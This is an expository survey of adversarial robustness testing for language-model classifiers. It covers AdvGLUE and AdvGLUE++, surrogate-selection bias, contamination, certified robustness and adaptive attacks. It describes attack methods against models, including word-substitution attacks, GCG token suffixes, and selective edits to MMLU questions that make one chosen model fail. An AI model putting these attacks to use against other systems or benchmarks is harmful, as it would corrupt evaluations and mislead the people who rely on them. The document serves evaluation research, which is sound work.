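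In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had researchers do the editing instead of crowd workers. A *contrast set* is a small group of texts that differ slightly from an existing test example and usually have a different correct answer. For IMDb, three people spent about 70 hours creating contrast sets from the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. In one negative review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy".

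BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews correctly and 84.2% of the experts' revisions. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the drop wasn't simply due to confusing revisions. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT set-up and training data as Kaushik and colleagues, whose best BERT model without revised training data had scored 88.3% on crowd workers' revisions. The experts' revisions therefore seem to have been harder for BERT, which was about four points less accurate on them.

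Gardner and colleagues also report *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. BERT's consistency on IMDb was 77.8%, about as low as the two accuracy figures allow, which means that it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly all of the other 22% of pairs, it gave the same answer to both versions even though the verdict had changed. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was nevertheless close to that of people.

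Neither group consulted a model while editing. Gardner and colleagues avoided doing so because watching a model's answers would have biased the edits towards that model's faults. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

### DynaSent: sentences that fooled a sentiment model

Potts and colleagues built DynaSent by looking for new sentences that a strong sentiment model got wrong. The dataset has 121,634 sentences and three labels: positive, negative and neutral. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the test sets contain only sentences on which at least four of them agreed.

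For the first round, the researchers trained a RoBERTa model on five existing datasets and used it to search Yelp for difficult sentences. Half of their sample consisted of sentences from one-star reviews that the model classified as positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it classified as negative. Nobody altered these sentences. The model labeled one of them, "I was very mistaken, it was much more!", as negative, but four of the five workers labeled it as positive.

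The second round used a new model that was also trained on the first round's sentences. Crowd workers edited sentences from Yelp to fool it, using the model's answers as feedback. For example, the model labeled "This concept is really cool in name only" positive, while most people labeled it negative. About 19% of the sentences the workers entered fooled the model.

At first, the researchers let some workers write without a starting sentence, but these workers tended to reuse any trick that worked. Dozens of their sentences attributed an opinion to someone else and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A test set full of one trick would mostly measure whether a model had learned that trick, so the researchers put the sentences written without a starting sentence only in the training data.

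The table gives F1 scores on the two test sets, averaged over the three labels.

| | Round 1 (3,600 sentences) | Round 2 (720 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second model | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| People (a cautious estimate) | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Potts and colleagues fixed the two scores of 33.3 in advance by selecting each test set so that the model used to collect it would do no better than chance. The other scores are more informative. After training on sentences like those in the first round's test set, the second model came within seven points of human performance on that set. On the second round, it scored far below the first model, despite training on more varied data, because the workers had targeted its weaknesses rather than the first model's.

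The human figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted every dissenting vote as an error. In the second round, 116 of 244 workers never disagreed with the majority label.

Potts and colleagues planned to collect a new round of DynaSent whenever a model solved the existing ones. Like ANLI, it is a fixed set for anyone who uses only the published rounds.

### Ignoring one edit and noticing another

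A model can classify sentences well after edits that preserve the correct label and poorly after edits that reverse it, or the other way around. Suppose three models all classify the same 100 source sentences correctly. Each sentence has two edited versions, one with the same correct label and one with the opposite label.

| Model | Accuracy after harmless edits | Accuracy after edits that reverse the sentiment |
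|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always changes its answer | 0% | 100% |
| Understands both edits | 100% | 100% |

The word-level attacks in AdvGLUE are meant to preserve a sentence's sentiment, so they cannot distinguish a model that never changes its answer from one that understands both label-preserving and label-changing edits. Contrast sets alone have a similar limitation. Their edits usually change the correct label, so a model that always changes its answer can do as well as one that understands both kinds of edit.

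Real models are too sensitive to some edits and not sensitive enough to others. TextFooler changes BERT's prediction on most film reviews, usually without changing whether a reader finds them favourable, yet BERT missed about a fifth of the reversals in the IMDb contrast sets. The two failure rates are not comparable, because TextFooler searches for edits that fool the model and the contrast-set editors did not. But together they show that making a classifier less responsive to edits would not fix both problems, and could make it miss more reversals.

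The conflict is especially sharp in sentiment classification, because edits meant to preserve the sentiment and edits meant to reverse it tend to fall on the same words. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK start with the words that most affect the model's score, which in a review are often words like "great" or "worst". The workers who reversed the IMDb reviews also replaced "great" and "worst" particularly often. When "less" in "far less funny" is changed to "smaller", a model is supposed to still classify the phrase as negative, but when it is changed to "more", the model should classify it as positive.

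Some training methods penalise a model for changing its answer after a small shift in the word vectors. Antonyms can have similar vectors, so these methods could teach the model to overlook the difference between a word and its antonym. The AdvGLUE results don't show whether this happens, because models trained with these methods would also have to be tested on contrast sets.

### Current use

AdvGLUE's sentiment sentences are now part of larger test suites for language models. aiXamine, a suite hosted by the Qatar Computing Research Institute, prompts a model for the sentiment of each sentence, extracts "positive" or "negative" from the reply, and reports accuracy overall and for each attack.

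To interpret the overall score, a reader needs to know whether the suite used AdvGLUE's test set or its development set, because always answering "positive" would score 58% on the first and 51% on the second. The reader also needs the model's accuracy on the source sentences. The documentation contains mistakes, such as describing BERT-ATTACK as a method that inserts typos.

The suite presents the result as information about the risk that adversaries could break a model's safeguards and misuse it, but the test gives little support for that. A model that misreads "smaller funny" has misjudged a film review, and none of these sentences contains a request for anything its developers have forbidden.

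Work published in 2026 still uses the older sentiment data. *LBA* tests its new word-substitution attack on film reviews, and the 2026 revision of *Robustness Over Time* includes SST-2 among its tasks. Many of today's language models were probably trained on these reviews, since the datasets have been public for more than a decade. That could raise a model's accuracy on the source sentences without helping it handle altered ones.

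## How the choice of attacked model and publication affect the scores

When researchers build a static benchmark by attacking models, they keep the altered sentences that fooled those models, called surrogates. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the surrogates is therefore at a disadvantage, even if it is no easier to fool in general than other models.

In a hypothetical example, researchers alter 1,000 sentences without changing the correct answers. The surrogate model gets 200 of them wrong, and those 200 become the benchmark. The researchers then test three other models on it.

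| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with the surrogate | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, built from the same base model as the surrogate | 200 | 150 | 80% | 25% |
| B, unrelated to the surrogate | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| C, unrelated to the surrogate | 300 | 60 | 70% | 70% |

A and B are equally fragile, but B scores 55 points higher. C is more fragile than A but still scores much higher. B and C share only as many errors with the surrogate as expected by chance, so the benchmark happens to measure them correctly. If the surrogate had been a close relative of B, A and B could have swapped scores.

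In the InfoBERT paper, RoBERTa did much better than BERT on the TextFooler examples made to fool BERT, and much worse on those made to fool RoBERTa, so one of the two sets must have ranked the models wrongly.

### How much selection explains in AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE's transfer filter kept a word-level example only if it fooled all three surrogates, so the surrogates would score 0% on these examples. For the published results, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of BERT and RoBERTa with different random seeds. The table averages each model's accuracy over the five word-level attacks.

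| Model | Average accuracy on word-level attacks |
|---|---|
| The three surrogates | 0%, by construction |
| BERT, new copy | 39.8% |
| ELECTRA | 46.0% |
| RoBERTa, new copy | 56.0% |
| T5 | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 67.2% |
| ALBERT | 67.5% |

The new copy of BERT got about 40% of these examples right, so many of the original errors disappeared with retraining. It still got the other 60% wrong and came last. Its low score probably comes partly from its resemblance to a surrogate and partly from real fragility, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

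The filter also can't explain all of BERT's below-chance results, because BERT did even worse on examples that did not go through it. These 1,760 examples, about 35% of the test set, are appended distractions and material written by people or built from templates. BERT scored 24.2% on the distractions and between 10.5% and 23.2% on the four other collections. Those collections contain hard questions, but it is odd that appending a random web address or "and true is true" would make BERT wrong three times out of four. AdvGLUE may have kept only the additions that fooled the surrogates, although the paper describes no such step.

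### The reply from ELECTRA

Wang and colleagues conclude that their examples transfer across architectures and reveal weaknesses that several models share, rather than working mainly against relatives of BERT and RoBERTa. They cite ELECTRA, which they did not attack and which has a lower average on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa.

The examples clearly do transfer. All the models they tested lost at least 30 points compared with GLUE. But the comparison with ELECTRA depends on two of the five tasks:

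| Task | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| QQP | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| QNLI | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| MNLI | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| RTE | 23.0 | 45.4 |

On the first three tasks, ELECTRA averages 56.0 and RoBERTa 53.5. ELECTRA scores lower than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, where it does so much worse than guessing that the labels may have been mixed up.

Even without that doubt, the reply would answer only half of the objection. ELECTRA's score shows that a model can do badly without having been a surrogate, but not that RoBERTa would have scored the same if the researchers had attacked another model. RoBERTa could be more robust than ELECTRA and still have lost several points because of the selection. To find out, someone would have to build a second set by attacking ELECTRA, using the same source sentences and checks, and see how much each model's score changed.

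### Models that are different without being better

Bowman and Dahl worry about the effect on research, because a developer can rise on an adversarially built leaderboard by making fewer errors than the attacked model or just by making different ones. The benchmark has no examples that would expose the new errors. Model C in the first table benefits this way. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could even do this on purpose, by training a new model only on text that the attacked model never saw, so that the two models would rarely share the same odd mistakes.

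Bowman and Dahl also object that an adversarially selected test set leaves out whatever the attacked model already does well. If that model handles negation perfectly, the test won't include negation, and a later model that handles it badly won't lose any points. AdvGLUE partly avoids this by including CheckList's negation templates. The objection is also weaker for a benchmark of robustness than for one of general language understanding, since nobody expects AdvGLUE to cover all of English. But the worry about different errors applies fully to AdvGLUE. The AdvGLUE paper cites Bowman and Dahl in support of careful annotation but doesn't discuss their case against adversarial selection.

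Phang and colleagues measured these effects with 18 different models in the role of adversary. Their main experiments didn't alter any sentences. They used a procedure called AFLite to pick out the hardest examples from existing datasets, as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data, 10% in the case of MNLI, and use it to turn every example into a vector.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training vectors.
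3. Remove every example that a large enough share of these classifiers gets right.
4. Repeat with what is left, until few examples qualify for removal.

They then tested separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on the remaining evaluation examples. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the part selected with the strongest version of DeBERTa.

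The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, even excluding cases where the tested model and the adversary had the same base. Models that shared a base with the adversary did much worse than they otherwise would have, although they had been fine-tuned separately. AdvGLUE's BERT was also fine-tuned separately from an adversary with the same base.

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Selection may make a dataset unreliable for comparing models, or it may leave so many very hard examples that every model is close to guessing and small chance differences determine their order. On MNLI and SNLI, the models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the instability. Guessing is less of a concern for AdvGLUE, where the ten models' averages range from 30 to 61, though it could affect the order of the top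 three, which are only four points apart.

AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the most debatable labels influenced the comparison most. AdvGLUE's human check, which required four out of five votes, partly protects it from this problem.

### AdvGLUE++ and its new surrogates

By 2023, BERT and RoBERTa poorly represented the models that people wanted to test. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore built AdvGLUE++ by attacking three generative language models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. These models have no output layer with a score for each label, so the attacks used the probability that the model assigned to each label word after the prompt.

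AdvGLUE++ covers the same five tasks as AdvGLUE and takes its source sentences from the same GLUE development sets. It has about 42,000 examples, more than eight times as many as AdvGLUE's test set, but many share a source sentence. For instance, the 7,734 QNLI examples made by attacking StableVicuna come from at most 1,000 source pairs.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE and on the three parts of AdvGLUE++, with GPT-3.5's average for comparison. One MNLI column covers the same kinds of text as the training data, and the other covers different kinds.

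| Test set | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, same kinds | MNLI, other kinds | QNLI | RTE | GPT-4 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 69.92% | 92.18% | 69.97% | 68.03% | 80.16% | 88.81% | 78.18% | 67.37% |
| AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 77.17% | 23.14% | 65.74% | 61.71% | 57.51% | 48.58% | 55.64% | 49.23% |
| AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 84.56% | 68.76% | 47.43% | 31.47% | 76.40% | 45.32% | 58.99% | 50.42% |
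| AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 78.58% | 51.02% | 71.39% | 61.88% | 65.43% | 51.79% | 63.34% | 59.73% |

GPT-4's average is 15 to 23 points lower on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are still vulnerable to strong attacks, despite doing well on the older benchmark.

AdvGLUE++ has only word-level attacks, while AdvGLUE also has other kinds, so the difference in scores is clearer when only word-level attacks are compared. GPT-4's average error rate on these was 19.8% in AdvGLUE, but 40.5%, 46.8% and 35.5% in the three parts of AdvGLUE++.

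GPT-4 scored 7 to 15 points higher on the sentiment task in AdvGLUE++ than on the one in AdvGLUE. The mix of examples may be the reason. About a third of AdvGLUE's sentiment sentences contain appended distractions or come from CheckList templates, and AdvGLUE++ has neither. QCRI's *SST2*, a documentation page for the aiXamine test suite, describes a test that uses the AdvGLUE++ sentiment sentences. A good score on that test shouldn't be treated as equivalent to a good score on AdvGLUE's sentiment task.

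The three parts of AdvGLUE++ also nearly provide the experiment missing from the ELECTRA argument, since they share the same tasks, source data and types of attack and differ only in the surrogate. GPT-4's score on QQP varies by 46 points across the three parts. StableVicuna is Vicuna with further training from human feedback, yet replacing one with the other as the surrogate changes GPT-4's score on the second MNLI column by 30 points. If the labels are right, such large differences suggest that a model's score on examples transferred from one surrogate is a poor predictor of its score on examples transferred from another.

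### Whether the AdvGLUE++ labels are right

Wang, Chen and colleagues say that the attacks preserve the meaning of the sentences, but they mention no human check in describing how they built AdvGLUE++. For the original AdvGLUE, crowd workers rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw.

Wrong labels lower scores in a predictable way. On a task with two labels, let *a* be the share of altered inputs that a model understands correctly and *w* the share of labels that are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's own errors, then:

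measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

With no wrong labels, a model that understands 90% of the inputs scores 20 points higher than one that understands 70%. If 30% of the labels are wrong, they score 66% and 58%. If half are wrong, both score 50%, and if more than half are wrong, the better model scores lower. Wrong labels therefore lower the scores of good models most and bring all models' scores closer together.

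GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 10 points on AdvGLUE's QQP examples, but on the QQP examples made by attacking Alpaca, it scored 23.14% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.62%. On the RTE examples made by attacking Vicuna, both scored 45.32%. GPT-4's scores also fell more than GPT-3.5's on average, whichever surrogate the attack used. If resemblance to the surrogates were the main cause of these drops, we might expect GPT-3.5's scores to fall more, because Alpaca's developers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5.

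The paper highlights SemAttack's 89.2% success rate against GPT-4 on the QQP examples made against Alpaca (AdvGLUE uses the name CompAttack instead of SemAttack). Random guessing would be wrong only half the time. Pairs of duplicate questions are especially easy to spoil, because replacing a word in only one question can make "not equivalent" the right answer.

Still, wrong labels probably don't explain everything. The formula reduces GPT-4's 92% on AdvGLUE's questions to 23% only if about 82% of the labels are wrong, which seems too many. Most of the sentiment labels must also be right, or GPT-4 could not have matched up to 85% of them. The low scores most likely come from both real errors and wrong labels, in proportions that differ by task. Without a human check, the QQP and RTE figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 is fragile.

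Other work shows why a check is necessary. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people change words in texts by hand to fool a sentiment classifier. They succeeded about half the time, but a separate group of annotators found that only 58% of the successful examples kept the intended sentiment. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers, reports that human judges found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the examples, far fewer than the automatic similarity scores had suggested. One reason was that the automatic measure averaged over sentences, so a long text could score well even if the meaning of one sentence had changed completely. The 11% can't be applied to AdvGLUE++ because the judges assessed meaning rather than labels.

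### Lowering one model's score on purpose

The surrogate effect in AdvGLUE is a by-product of how its makers chose examples. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) produced such an effect deliberately in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They took MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and searched for small edits to its questions that would make one chosen model fail while others still answered correctly. To limit computation, they used only the 285 questions in MMLU's development set.

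One experiment used BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, to attack Mistral-7B. In a stricter version, the search accepted an edit only if Mistral-7B got the question wrong and the other two models got it right.

| Model | Original questions | Ordinary BAE attack | BAE with the added requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (target) | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 68% | 74% |
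| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 64% | 71% |

The ordinary attack lowered all three models' scores. With the added requirement, the target lost 13 points and the others lost nothing. The experiment shows that there are enough edits that hurt only the target to change a published comparison. The other two models' stability isn't itself a finding, because the search was designed to ensure it.

The edits can even reverse a ranking. When they targeted Qwen2-7B, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, while that of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. The smaller model's final lead is about 11 questions and could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why its 16-point deficit disappeared. Some of the other results are unusable for now, because Dubrovsky and colleagues compare scores on college chemistry questions alone with original scores on all subjects.

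They also trained a separate language model to paraphrase the questions. After three rounds of training, its paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 71%. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. The best attempt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 86%, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 16 points on the same questions.

If two other models still choose the correct option, as the added requirement specifies, the edit has probably not spoiled the question. AdvGLUE's transfer filter selects for the opposite result, so it may favour spoiled examples. Dubrovsky and colleagues still relied on automatic limits on meaning and grammar, and some of their edits were strange, such as inserting the word "altitude" into technical questions.

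These experiments required the target model's internal probabilities or many of its answers, so an outsider could not easily repeat them on a closed model. Benchmark builders do not have this problem with open models, and a reader who saw only the finished questions would have trouble noticing if they had used the same methods.

### What publication gives away

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check it, but it also means models can be trained on it. AdvGLUE was partly exposed from the start because its source sentences come from GLUE's development sets, which anyone can download with the correct answers. A model trained on "far less funny than the original" with the label negative may correctly label the altered version, "far smaller funny", because it memorized the original.

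AdvGLUE assigned each source sentence to either the test or the development set, so all altered versions of a sentence stayed in the same set. This prevented anyone from learning the answer to a hidden test example from a published altered version of the same sentence. But the originals of the hidden examples were public, and so were most of the attack methods. A developer could have run those attacks on the same GLUE sentences, using new copies of BERT and RoBERTa, and produced a fair approximation of the hidden set.

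The development examples are online with their answers. A preview on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, shows the altered hypothesis "Bars and restaurants are pragmatic places" next to its label, "neutral". Any program that collects web pages for training data could pick up both.

Developers can also train on the known types of attack without using the benchmark's sentences. Distractions make up 386 of the 1,864 MNLI test examples, and the paper prints the three endings it takes from the stress tests. A model could learn to ignore these endings with a few hours of fine-tuning and still be just as easily distracted by a new phrase. This happened in 2017 with Jia and Liang's retrained system, which handled misleading sentences at the end of a paragraph but not at the beginning. Phang and colleagues mention later studies in which training on adversarially collected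 examples improved scores on other adversarial sets but lowered them on different kinds of ordinary text.

### The hidden test set

While the AdvGLUE test set was private, developers uploaded their models to CodaLab, a platform that runs submitted code, and received a score and a breakdown by type of attack.

This arrangement worked for models that could be uploaded. OpenAI does not release GPT-4's parameters, so it could only be tested by sending the sentences to OpenAI, as Wang, Chen and colleagues did in 2023. They would not have needed to send the labels, but after that the sentences were out of the team's control.

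The AdvGLUE website still describes the test set as hidden and gives instructions for submitting a model, although the same page announces the test set's release in January 2024. It is unclear whether the submission system still accepts models, but it can no longer keep the test set secret. The release includes the original GLUE sentences and the attack used for each example, which makes it easier to study errors but also to train models on the test set.

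### Evidence of contamination

*Contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is hard to establish for the models that people most want to test. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI does not publish the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dubrovsky and colleagues can say only that parts of MMLU may have been in their models' training data.

In the 2023 results, GPT-4 classified 87.4% of the unaltered sentiment sentences correctly with the basic prompt, compared with 96.0% for the best model on the leaderboard. If GPT-4 had memorised GLUE's labels, it should have done better. This is weak evidence that the public source data had not helped it much, at least on sentiment. This evidence doesn't apply to models trained since January 2024, which could have seen the altered sentences too.

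GPT-4's lower scores on AdvGLUE++ could be due to memorisation of the older set, the new surrogates or the unchecked labels, so they are not evidence of contamination. A proper test would apply the original attacks, with the original surrogates and the same human check, to sentences that have never been online. A model that did much better on AdvGLUE than on these new examples would probably have seen AdvGLUE during training.

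### Renewing the examples

A benchmark's makers can also replace its examples before models learn them. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that developers could fine-tune models on their published prompts to get past the tests. The team plans to generate new prompts automatically and keep them private for future evaluations, and says it can do the same for AdvGLUE++. Generating examples automatically takes little work, but the new labels would be open to the same doubts as the old ones unless people checked each batch.

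Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on people instead. Writers produce examples in rounds, as they did for ANLI, and try to fool a stronger model in each round. Potts and colleagues used the platform for the second round of DynaSent. According to Bowman and Dahl, the reasons given for this approach in the Dynabench documentation are that fixed benchmarks saturate, contain accidental patterns, encourage overfitting and can mislead.

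New rounds avoid contamination until they are published, but they don't remove the surrogate effect. Each round selects examples against a particular model, which puts that model and related models at a disadvantage, as happened to the newer model in DynaSent's second round. Scores from different rounds also aren't comparable, because both the sentences and the target model have changed. A developer whose model scores 60% on one round and 50% on the next can't tell whether the model got worse or the test got harder.

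Bowman and Dahl propose keeping a non-adversarial benchmark for frequent use and adding occasional adversarial competitions. In these competitions, people would look for valid failures in each of several systems, and the organisers would compare how hard they were to find. No system would then have the advantage of being tested only on another system's mistakes.

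## Fixed examples compared with attacks aimed at each model

Even a new benchmark tests a model on sentences that someone chose before seeing that model's answers, while an adaptive attack searches for inputs that the particular model gets wrong. The two tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Accuracy on one variant and on the worst variant

Suppose a test has *n* source sentences. For a sentence *x*ᵢ with the correct label *y*ᵢ, let *B*(*x*ᵢ) be its *permitted variants*, meaning all the versions that the rules of the test allow and that keep the label *y*ᵢ. A fixed set stores one variant, *s*ᵢ. For a model *f*, the two quantities are:

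accuracy on stored variants = (1/*n*) Σ 𝟙[*f*(*s*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

worst-case accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min over *x*′ in *B*(*x*ᵢ) of 𝟙[*f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ]

The second formula counts a sentence only if the model classifies every permitted variant correctly. If the stored variant is one of the permitted ones, every sentence that counts in the second formula also counts in the first, so accuracy on the stored variants cannot be lower than worst-case accuracy.

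This holds only if both figures use the same source sentences and the attack's rules permit the stored edit. If the fixed set contains appended web addresses and the attack can only substitute synonyms, either figure could be higher. The comparison also doesn't apply to hard examples such as those in ANLI, which have no source sentence to vary.

In this invented example, two models classify all four source sentences correctly. Each sentence has three permitted variants, and the table marks those each model gets wrong.

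| Source sentence | Stored variant | Second variant | Third variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting is superb" | "The acting is supurb" | "The acting is excellent" (B wrong) | "The performances are superb" |
| "A dull and endless sequel" | "A boring and endless sequel" | "A dull and endles sequel" | "A dull and endless follow-up" (B wrong) |
| "I loved every minute" | "I adored every minute" (B wrong) | "I lovedd every minute" | "I loved every moment" |
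| "The plot makes no sense" | "The plto makes no sense" (A wrong) | "The story makes no sense" | "The plot makes zero sense" |

Each model gets three of the four stored variants right, so both score 75%. An attacker who tries all the variants fools Model A on one sentence and Model B on three. Worst-case accuracy is therefore 75% for A and 25% for B.

In practice, a search tries only some of the permitted variants and can miss errors, so the accuracy it measures is at least as high as worst-case accuracy. The measured accuracy can also be higher than accuracy on the stored variants. A search that tried only the second variants in the table would give 100% for A and 75% for B.

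Real texts have too many possible variants to test them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace any word of an IMDb film review with one of a few similar words. Half of the reviews had at least 10³¹ permitted variants. Suppose a model misclassifies one in a thousand variants of a review. Testing one random variant would have a 0.1% chance of exposing this weakness, and testing 1,000 would have a 63% chance. A guided search usually needs fewer attempts than random picking.

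### Guarantees that cover every permitted variant

Jia and colleagues also found a way to approach worst-case accuracy from below, by proving for some reviews that no permitted combination of substitutions can change the model's answer. Such a proof is called a *certificate*, and the share of reviews that have the right answer and a certificate is the *certified accuracy*. This gives the following order:

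certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a search

Their method is *interval bound propagation*. A very simple classifier can illustrate it by giving every word a number, adding the numbers, and answering "positive" if the total is above zero. The example input is "A great film".

| Word | Permitted choices and their numbers | Lowest number |
|---|---|---|
| A | A (0.0) | 0.0 |
| great | great (2.0), good (1.2), fine (0.5) | 0.5 |
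| film | film (0.1), movie (−0.2) | −0.2 |

The lowest possible total is 0.3, which is still positive, so none of the six combinations can change the answer. The calculation uses only the lowest number for each word, without listing the combinations, so it also works when there are 10³¹ of them.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and passes them through several layers. The method calculates the lowest and highest value each number can take, uses those limits to calculate limits for the next layer, and so on to the output. The limits can be too wide. If two permitted words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each number can be as low as 0, so the method also allows for (0, 0), which matches neither word. A model can therefore be robust on a review that the method fails to certify.

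To keep the limits narrow, Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the limits allow. They compared this with ordinary training and with *data augmentation*, which added four random variants of each training review. They then attacked 1,000 test reviews with a genetic search, which keeps a group of 60 variants and changes and combines them over 40 rounds. The table shows the results for a convolutional network, a type of model that processes short runs of neighbouring words.

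| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random variants added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the last model, worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so even a perfect attacker could lower accuracy by less than one point beyond what the genetic search achieved. For the model trained on random variants, worst-case accuracy could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. A better attack might defeat that model almost completely, or the limits might be too wide to show how robust it is.

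Training for this guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. A simpler method would be to give the same vector to all words connected by a chain of permitted substitutions. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A certificate covers only the listed substitutions, not typos, added sentences or paraphrases. It also assumes that every permitted variant keeps the correct label, which nobody can check for 10³¹ variants. Jia and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which people judged that a search using similar substitutions preserved the labels. Their own examples include changing "best" to "better", which weakens the praise. If enough such changes reverse a review's verdict, a model with a certificate for that review must misclassify the reversed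 version.

Interval bounds also work poorly for deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified result for interval bounds with BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become useless. *SAFER* (2020) presents a method that doesn't depend on a model's internal structure. It reports a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDb with BERT, whereas an ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

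Certified accuracies from different papers aren't directly comparable. The interval method certified 74.2% of IMDb reviews in its own paper and 79.74% in the SAFER paper. The figure depends on the model and the list of permitted substitute words. A shorter list makes a guarantee easier to obtain but less useful.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Image-classification researchers learned the difference between existing attacks and adaptive ones by repeatedly breaking published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. They examined nine defences, all from one machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the model.

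Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, changing the pixels slightly at each step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Seven of the nine defences depended on making the gradient useless. Images that fooled the model still existed, but following the gradient no longer led to them. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around this, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

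Thermometer encoding, one of these defences, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. Because the row changes in jumps, an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, designed their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy under it. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the jumps, and their attack lowered the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

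The original results already showed that the developers' direct attack had missed many errors. It lowered the defended model's accuracy only to 80%, while images made to fool a different model lowered it to 67%. The direct attack was allowed to make the same changes, so worst-case accuracy could not be above 67%.

In another case, a defence randomly resized and padded images. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, which would account for more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that stronger attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

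Adaptive tests then became normal practice, but many of them were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen newer defences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced every defence's accuracy to substantially below the published figure. Developers had often taken an attack that defeated an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

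Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. If so, a program that runs the same search against every model is better than a fixed set of examples but may still overestimate the robustness of a model with an unusual defence. They claim only that the published tests had not shown that the thirteen defences worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

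These results don't transfer directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount in the direction of a gradient. But the reason for the failures also applies to text. A developer can adjust a defence until it withstands the known attacks, and a later attacker can then study the finished defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

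### Attack success depends on computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how attacks on text classifiers improve as the attacker uses more computation. They fine-tuned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on several tasks, including detecting spam emails and classifying IMDb reviews. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters.

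Their attacks left the original text unchanged and added a short string of tokens, usually at the end. The simplest attack tried random strings. The strongest, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), started with ten arbitrary tokens and used the model's gradients to find promising replacements, keeping the best one in each round. The strings are usually gibberish, so a person would notice them, but they rarely change the correct label. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on samples from the tasks where an added string could change the label, including both of these.

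Attacks succeeded smoothly more often as they used more computation, for models of all sizes. On the spam task, an attack that used one millionth of the computation from a Pythia model's original training succeeded about half the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, an attack that used the same fraction succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the rate still rose as the attacker used more computation.

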